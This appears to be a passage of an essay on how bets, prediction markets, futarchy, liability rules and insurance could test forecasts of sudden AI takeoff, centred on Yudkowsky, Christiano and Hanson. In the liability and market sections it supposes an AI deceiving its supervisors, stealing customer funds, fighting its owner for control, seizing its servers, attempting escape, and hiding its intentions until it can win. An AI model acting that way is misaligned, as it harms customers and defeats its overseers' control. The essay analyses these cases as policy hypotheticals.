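The bet Christiano and Yudkowsky did make was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six very hard problems for the world's best secondary-school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). They bet on whether an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

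Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. A win would therefore favor Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of two, which is one bit of information. If no AI won, Christiano's forecast would be favored by 92% to 84%, a factor of only 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit. An onlooker who had trusted the two men equally could trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a win, or Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky otherwise. A commenter thought this far too strong for a question neither man had studied closely and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

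In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of the six IMO problems. OpenAI's model earned 35 of the 42 points, according to the company's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. That was enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

The result was close. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that five problems were just enough for gold, and those five happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve. The remaining problem was much harder than anything an AI had solved by then. If one of the five had been slightly harder, the same models might have missed gold, and Christiano would have won. He had worried about this kind of luck beforehand. He was surer that AI would fail on the hardest problem, giving it only a 4% chance of success, but Yudkowsky didn't take up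 that bet.

It is less clear what a gold medal should imply about takeoff. Christiano wrote in advance that it might raise his probability of a hard, or sudden, takeoff from 30% to 50%. He gave gold an 8% chance, so to be consistent he would have had to lower his probability of a hard takeoff only to about 28% if four years passed without an AI winning gold (0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 28% ≈ 30%).

Yet he also wrote that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had been working on theorem proving. By 2025 the subject was less neglected, and two of the largest AI companies reached the same score in the same month. OpenAI partly credited "test-time compute scaling", which means giving a model more computation while it works on a problem. This looks more like an industry advancing together than one project pulling away from everyone else. Yudkowsky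 deserves credit for the forecast, but it would be a stretch to count it as evidence for foom.

A commenter also guessed that most people working in deep learning would have put the probability above 16%. If so, being right about the medal didn't require an unusual theory of AI.

### Fifteen percent in a year

In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll arranged the largest of these bets, on whether AI will soon cause explosive economic growth. The philosopher William MacAskill put up $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side with $25,000 each, and Andrew Ho bet $200,000 against those two. All the stakes are at 4-1 odds, so the break-even probability is 20%.

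The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) are unusually careful. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure from a year or more earlier. If the figure peaked at $70,000, fell to $60,000 in a recession and recovered to $69,000 a year later, that 15% growth wouldn't count, because the figure would have to reach $80,500. The parties also agreed to use the Bureau of Economic Analysis' official series and to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

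Nobody pays until the bet is settled, so the interest rate doesn't distort the odds as it did with Caplan's $100. The payoff problem remains, but it is milder. If MacAskill's side wins, the country will have just become much richer, so an extra dollar will probably matter less, and his side may not collect at all if the growth ends in disaster. MacAskill's own winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, and a donation might be worth more to him then than cash. The 20% break-even is therefore only a rough guide to what he believes. The bet has no escrow and relies on the parties' reputations.

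Alex Tabarrok, who called betting a tax on bullshit, thought both sides of this bet were sincere. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he described their disagreement as genuine and important and sided with Moll.

The threshold is high for a national economy, though some people would call it modest. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) described explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, quoted in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, used a similar figure. Barnett wins if world output or world energy use exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043. Including energy was a good idea because a fast-growing AI industry might raise power use before statisticians worked out how to value its output. Caplan was also ready to bet against Barnett on growth, although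 he admitted he would probably lose an earlier AI bet to Barnett.

With a 15% threshold, Moll could win even after a boom that would astonish most economists. If US income per person grew by 10% every year from 2027 to 2033, it would almost double, and MacAskill would still owe him $10,000.

### Growth without foom, and foom without growth

Moll and Imas (2026) wrote in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they doubt that it will produce double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years, because this would require several things at once. Firms would have to automate work across the whole economy, people would have to keep spending heavily on whatever had been automated, and someone would have to buy the extra output. AI would also have to automate research without causing cyber incidents that wiped out the gains.

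An industry's contribution to economic growth depends on its share of spending. If an industry receives 10% of all spending and doubles its output in a year, it adds about ten percentage points to growth. But if the extra output makes its products so cheap that its share falls to 2%, the next doubling adds only about two points. AI could keep doubling its output while the growth rate fell, because people would be spending their money on things that still needed human workers or scarce land.

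Moll could therefore win even if foom were well under way. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument to Christiano in 2021. He expected AI to have little effect on world GDP until it could bypass the human economy entirely, and compared this to inventing a self-replicating organism, where 95% of the technology doesn't give you even 10% of the impact. Someone who agreed with him could take Moll's side and still expect foom in 2032. Foom might also prevent the Bureau of Economic Analysis from publishing the figures.

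MacAskill could also win the growth bet without foom. As with Hanson's hardware bet, the winning outcome could come from thousands of firms automating their work with similar AI systems, with no single project far ahead of the rest. The growth bet is a good test of whether AI will quickly make Americans richer, but a poor way to choose between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because neither man's view of foom determines which side he should take.

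### When is AI speeding up its own research?

A closer test would be whether AI is accelerating AI research, since that has to happen first for foom to occur. In 2021, Christiano suggested measuring how well AI advances AI without human input, and he expected steady improvement on that task. Evidence from Google DeepMind in late 2026 shows how hard it would be to bet on this without defining it first.

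In October 2026, Google reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Then, in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

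Suppose two people had bet in September on whether DeepMind would say by the end of the year that AI was speeding up its research. The skeptic would cite the October statement, the believer would cite the November one, and both would claim to have won. The statements may not conflict. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be very important while overall progress stayed steady, if each further improvement had become harder to find. He may also have been promoting his company.

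The IMO bet nearly led to a similar quarrel. Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano had specified an AI built before that summer's contest. On the copy of the betting page titled *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called this difference the largest point of confusion and asked to settle the bet on the narrower wording. If the first gold-level model had appeared in October 2025, both men could have claimed victory.

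The two bettors on DeepMind could have agreed that the believer wins if the company's capability index rises at least twice as fast in 2027 as its average rate over the previous two years. They would also need to agree on what happens if DeepMind changes the index or stops publishing it. They would still be relying on a company to measure its own progress, whereas Moll and MacAskill can rely on a statistical agency with no stake in their bet.

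## Markets, insurance and liability as ways to bet on foom

Moll and MacAskill had to find each other before they could bet. Ordinary betting markets have the same problem, because nobody can buy a contract until someone else wants to sell it. A question about how fast one lab's AI is improving itself might interest a dozen people, and they might all want to bet on the same side. Hanson designed a market that works even with one trader.

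### A price with one trader

In the scheme that Hanson (2007) set out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, a sponsor puts up some money, and a formula takes the other side of every trade. Suppose a question has two outcomes and a winning share pays $1. If the sponsor has sold *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares so far, the price of the next sliver of a "yes" share is

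*e*^(*y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*)).

The sponsor chooses *b*, and a larger *b* makes the price move less with each purchase. The price starts at 50 cents and rises as people buy "yes". In total, a trader pays the increase in *b* × ln(*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*)).

With *b* = 100, someone who buys 50 "yes" shares pays about $28 and moves the price from 50% to 62%. If she thinks the true chance is 62%, she should stop there. She expects to collect 0.62 × $50 = $31, for a profit of about $3. Anyone who thinks the chance is lower can buy "no" shares and push the price back down. If nobody else trades, the price stays at 62%.

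The sponsor pays for this. If the event happens after that single trade, she owes $50, has taken in $28, and loses $22. She loses most when traders push the price all the way to the right answer, but her loss can't exceed 100 × ln 2, or about $69, however many people trade. With a starting price of 5% instead of even odds, she could lose about $300 if the event happened, but she would expect to lose no more than about $20 if 5% was a fair estimate.

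This could make it affordable to run markets on obscure questions about AI. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* proposes putting $1 million of liquidity behind each of 100 questions about AI's future on Polymarket, a large commercial prediction market. Under Hanson's rule, a sponsor willing to lose $1 million on an even-odds question could set *b* at about 1.44 million. Moving the price from 50% to about 62% would then cost a trader about $405,000, which few people would spend to make a point.

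### What an extinction market would measure

Now suppose the question is whether AI will kill everyone by 2040. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% still won't pay 30 cents for a "yes" share, because it pays only if she is dead. A "no" share pays $1 in every future in which she is alive to spend it, so she buys that instead, as does a trader who thinks the chance is 1%. The formula would still produce a price for "yes", but that price would fall toward zero however likely traders thought extinction was. It would stop falling only when the remaining profit on "no" shares was worth less than the interest on a savings account.

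A commenter on the liquidity proposal had seen people reason this way even without real money at stake, betting against extinction for "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead." The commenter also thought that a market on a milder question, such as whether the world's population will fall by 10% within five years, could mislead. Traders would ignore the cases in which AI killed everyone, so the price would mostly leave out the risk from AI, even if AI was the most likely cause of such a fall.

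A market on an event that nearly everyone would survive avoids this. The proposal's example is an AI-enabled cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. A funder could promise $100 million for defenses if such an attack happened, or release the money earlier, when a trusted forecast of its probability reached 5%, 50% or 75%.

A better question for a foom market might be whether an AI will take control of the servers it runs on from its developer for at least a day. A rising price would be a useful warning, but it would give only the chance of the incident. Someone would still have to estimate how often such incidents end in extinction, and Hanson and Yudkowsky could disagree widely about that even if they agreed on the chance of the incident.

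### Betting on a pause

Futarchy would go further and use markets to choose policies. Hanson's *Futarchy* outlines a plan in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps starting with GDP and adding health, leisure and the environment. A proposal would become law when betting market prices clearly indicated that it would raise this measure.

The estimate comes from a pair of conditional markets. Suppose Congress is considering a two-year pause in training the most powerful AI models, and has defined a welfare index from 0 to 100. One contract pays a cent for each point the index reaches in 2040 if the pause becomes law, and refunds its buyers if it doesn't. The other has the same terms but pays only if there is no pause. Because of the refunds, a trader in the first contract has to estimate how the country would do with a pause, but not whether Congress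 will pass one. If the first trades at 67 cents and the second at 70, traders expect the index to be three points higher without a pause, so Congress drops it.

People can already extract rough conditional estimates from ordinary markets. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) described a scandal that raised the chance of Graham Platner leaving Maine's Democratic Senate primary from 9% to 96% in a day. The Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing that 9-point rise by 0.87, the increase in the probability of his leaving, suggests that Platner's candidacy lowered his party's chance of winning by about 10 points. This estimate assumes the scandal affected the race only through his likely departure. Nobody could calculate it until the scandal broke, whereas conditional contracts would have provided the figure all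 along.

A pause meant to prevent foom is a much harder case for futarchy, because the payoff problem returns. Suppose the pause would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 2%, that extinction scores zero, and that survivors would reach 67 points with a pause and 70 without. Expected welfare is 0.98 × 67 = 65.7 with the pause and 0.90 × 70 = 63 without it, so the pause should pass. But even traders who know all these numbers price both contracts as if humanity will survive, so the contracts trade at 67 and 70 cents and the pause fails.

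### Does a pause cause disasters?

The comparison still fails when the question leaves out extinction. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gave an example in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. It asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for the probability that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage under two conditions. The estimate was about 62% if the United States legislated a pause by the end of 2026, and about 8% if it did not.

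The model's reasoning was not a case against a pause, although its forecasts look like a strong one. In that reasoning, the legislation had a 1.5% chance of passing, and only a severe shock could get it through Congress. The shock would make both the pause and a disaster more likely. If the shock without a pause would have made a disaster 80% likely, the pause would have lowered the risk by 18 points, but the two forecasts would still make it look almost eight times as dangerous as doing nothing.

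Conditional prices show how likely an outcome is once people learn that a policy was adopted, but a decision maker needs to know what adopting it would do. Anders_H, a LessWrong writer, raised this objection to futarchy in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, using the example of a North Korean leader whose hold on power affected both a US election and the risk of a nuclear attack. The blogger Dynomight revived it in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* in June 2025.

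Hanson replied in the comments that prices converge on whichever conditional estimate makes traders the most money, and that decision makers should want that estimate too. Dynomight repeatedly asked whether he was claiming that prices would show a policy's effect. Hanson didn't answer the objection, because he wouldn't say which kind of estimate a decision requires, only that traders and decision makers should use the same kind.

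Dynomight also argued that giving the market control of the decision would not help, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price when trading ends, pays $1 a share for heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin. A is the better choice, but suppose traders might discover which way B lands before trading ends. B's price will soar if they learn it always lands heads, and its buyers will collect. If they learn it always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. Someone who pays *x* for a B share therefore expects to gain 0.59 × (1 − *x*), which is positive at any price below $1.

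Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, ran this market. B's nature was to be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, coin B rose to 90%.

### "Don't do that"

Hanson conceded in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* in August 2025 that prices in the coin markets were badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He blamed the order of events, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and then someone decides. He had warned about this problem since 1999. His remedy is to announce the decision shortly before making it and let people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would open a new market just before each possible date and include waiting as an option.

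This answer works well for the coins, because nobody has a reason to overpay for B if its nature is public before trading starts. It would also work fairly well for a scheduled vote on a pause if everyone had the same information. But legislators know things about their own plans that traders don't, and AI companies know things about their models. Hanson's remedy depends on these insiders trading enough to move the price.

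As another remedy, Hanson suggested in *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. He expected this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but admitted that estimates of what happens with one could still be biased. It would also be an odd way to decide on a pause meant to save everyone's life, since the government would have about a 5% chance of rejecting a pause it would otherwise accept.

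Refunds also reduce the expected profit from correcting a conditional price. The Manifold newsletter pointed out that traders won't correct one if their money can earn 4% elsewhere. In FutureSearch's example, a pause has a 1.5% chance of happening. A trader who knows that the "if pause" contract is 10 cents too cheap expects to gain only 0.015 × 10 cents, or 0.15 cents, because she will almost certainly get a refund. If the contract costs 50 cents, she could earn 2 cents in a year by keeping that money in a savings account. Prices on unlikely policies could therefore stay wrong for a long time, and a pause looks least likely before the emergency it's meant to prevent.

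The newsletter still defended futarchy, arguing that every form of government fails if people design it carelessly. It also reported that Manifold's users had played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors by futarchy and won 4–3. Random moves would win such a match half the time.

### Charging for near misses

In 2023 Hanson proposed a liability scheme aimed at foom in *Foom Liability*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that foom requires many things to go wrong together, so for each catastrophe he expected many near misses, such as an AI that tries to escape its owners and fails. If the law made near misses very expensive for AI companies, he reasoned, they would take precautions that also protected against the worst case.

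The owner of an AI that caused harm would owe

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*,

where *D* is the damages, *H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that the government sets, with *M* above zero and *F* above one. *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
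- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property that didn't belong to its owner

Suppose an AI agent at a financial firm deceives its careless supervisors and steals $10 million from customers. Four conditions contributed: agency, deception, negligent monitoring and theft. If *M* is also $10 million and *F* is 3, the firm owes $20 million × 3⁴ = $1.62 billion, and each further condition would triple that amount.

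| Conditions that contributed | Damages for $10 million of harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million |
| 2 | $180 million |
| 4 | $1.62 billion |
| 6 | $14.6 billion |
| 8 | $131 billion |

*M* matters when the harm is small. If the AI had stolen only $10,000 in the same way, the firm would still owe about $811 million. But an owner is liable only if somebody is harmed, so it would probably owe nothing for an escape attempt that hurt nobody, however alarming.

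Hanson would make the liability strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove the owner was careless. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers this way, because courts find it hard to say how much care is enough. In 2024 he added that much of the money should go to a more diffuse recipient than the victims. Otherwise a customer who lost $10 million and received $1.62 billion would have profited greatly from being robbed.

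Two of the conditions are now less useful as signs of foom, because companies sell AI agents that do a wide range of tasks. An agent that ruined a customer's accounts through an ordinary mistake might meet both conditions, and its owner would then owe nine times the base amount for harm that had little to do with foom.

### The insurer's bet

A startup worth $50 million can't lose more than $50 million, so it has little reason to care whether a court would order it to pay $1.62 billion or $131 billion. Hanson would therefore require AI companies to show that they could pay, usually by buying insurance.

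This would force insurers to bet. Suppose one charges a lab $10 million a year to cover a possible $1.62 billion claim. Ignoring its other costs, it breaks even if the yearly chance of a claim is 10/1,620, or about 0.6%. If it thinks the chance is 2%, it has to charge more than $32 million or persuade the lab to be more careful. It can send inspectors and refuse to cover reckless projects. The premium is also public, so outsiders can read it much like a market price, although it will include a margin for profit and risk. A lab that wanted to keep operating couldn't decline to take part, unlike the people who ignored Hanson's bet offers.

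Extinction would leave no claimants and no court, so an insurer has no financial reason to charge for it. Hanson answers this objection by pointing to near misses, but the premium then depends on how common they are. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is 1%. If there are 20 near misses for every catastrophe, an insurer should expect 0.2 claims a year and charge about $324 million for claims of $1.62 billion each. If there is one near miss for every five catastrophes, it should charge about $3.2 million, a hundredth as much for the same risk of extinction.

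Hanson's gradual view of AI makes frequent near misses plausible. Someone who expects an AI to hide its intentions until it can win should expect few near misses, and so would see labs paying very little to take an enormous risk. A reader of Hanson's post also worried that insurers might no longer be solvent when such strange futures arrived.

Even so, Yudkowsky gave the proposal some approval, which Hanson added to the post: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." Worldwide enforcement is a big condition, because a lab could otherwise move to a country that accepts worthless insurance. But Hanson had hoped for a rule that people could support whatever odds they gave foom, leaving them to argue only about *M* and *F*. The liability proposal brought him and Yudkowsky closer to that kind of agreement than any bet on foom did.

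### Insuring wages against robots

Hanson has also proposed insurance for workers, in the Overcoming Bias post *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*. A financial firm would split a diversified fund into two assets. Workers would buy the first, which would become the whole fund if, for example, the share of people in the labor force fell from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. Investors would buy the second, which would become the whole fund if that didn't happen by a set date. If the first asset sold for 3% of the fund's price, the public could read this as roughly a 3% chance of sudden mass automation.

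The payoff problem is mild for job insurance, since the people it pays would be alive and in need of money. They would pay extra for that protection, so the price would probably overstate the risk, as it does with fire insurance. Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. That policy would replace only one year of lost wages, and a worker who never expected to find another job would need many times as much coverage.

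Hanson complained that many people he knew said they were very worried about AI, but that he had not persuaded any of them to set this up. Even if one of them did, the price would track automation rather than foom, as his hardware bet did.

### Billions of dollars, mostly on sports

Hanson's general idea has become a very large business. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) put trading on Kalshi, a US prediction market, at about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About $68 billion of that was in parlays, which combine several bets and pay only if all of them win. By comparison, people traded $2.7 billion on the 2026 elections, down from $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026).

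Very little of the money has gone to questions about AI. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) found a few dozen AI markets with $25 million in total trading, and judged them too poor to inform decisions. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" markets, for example, rely on a website where users vote for the answers they prefer. The article's writer runs FutureSearch, which competes with prediction markets, but a weekly ranking based on user votes would still be a bad guide to takeoff speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* tried listing the questions that matter, including whether AI will be misaligned, and found that, unlike sports bets, they tended to be distant, conditional or hard to resolve.

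More trading doesn't reliably make prices more accurate. Asterisk found that busier markets were more accurate among those lasting at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship among shorter ones. This is mildly encouraging for markets on AI questions, which tend to run long, if people can be persuaded to trade on them.

The economist Justin Wolfers, who had helped make the academic case for freeing prediction markets from restrictions, had second thoughts in Platypus Economics' *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (2026). He still credited the markets with beating the polls, but thought the industry had used economists' ideas to build "a backdoor sportsbook." He was alarmed that a White House teleprompter operator had made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on what the president would say. Wolfers warned that markets can stop working once people suspect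 they are trading against such an insider.

Hanson's remedy for biased conditional prices is to let insiders trade. In a market on foom, the insiders would be engineers at a few AI companies. Their trades would make the price more accurate, but outsiders who expected to lose to them would leave. Hanson's scoring rule would help, because the sponsor offers trades at prices set by a formula even when no one else will trade. The sponsor would in effect be paying engineers to reveal what they know, and their employers might object.

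### Forecasters that don't need to collect

AI systems may make some of these markets unnecessary. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Asking AI forecasters thousands of conditional questions costs little because they don't tie up capital or need refunds. They also avoid the payoff problem, since they don't need to be promised money after an apocalypse. But people trust them because of their record on settled questions, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction.

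It is less certain how well AI systems can forecast conditional questions, which futarchy would need. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best humans, and a new test was under way.

Estimating a policy's effect is harder still. A forecaster could try to separate the effect of a pause from that of the shock that prompted it by working through every combination of other factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask of a human but only moderately expensive for an AI. To check whether AI forecasters can tell causes from correlations, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision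 and see what happens, which they can't do with real decisions by Congress.

The forecasters' record on AI is worse. Alexander wrote that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts dispute that forecasters have a special problem with AI. In the summer of 2026, the forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of the year. These are famous mathematical problems with $1 million prizes, and AI solved one that September.
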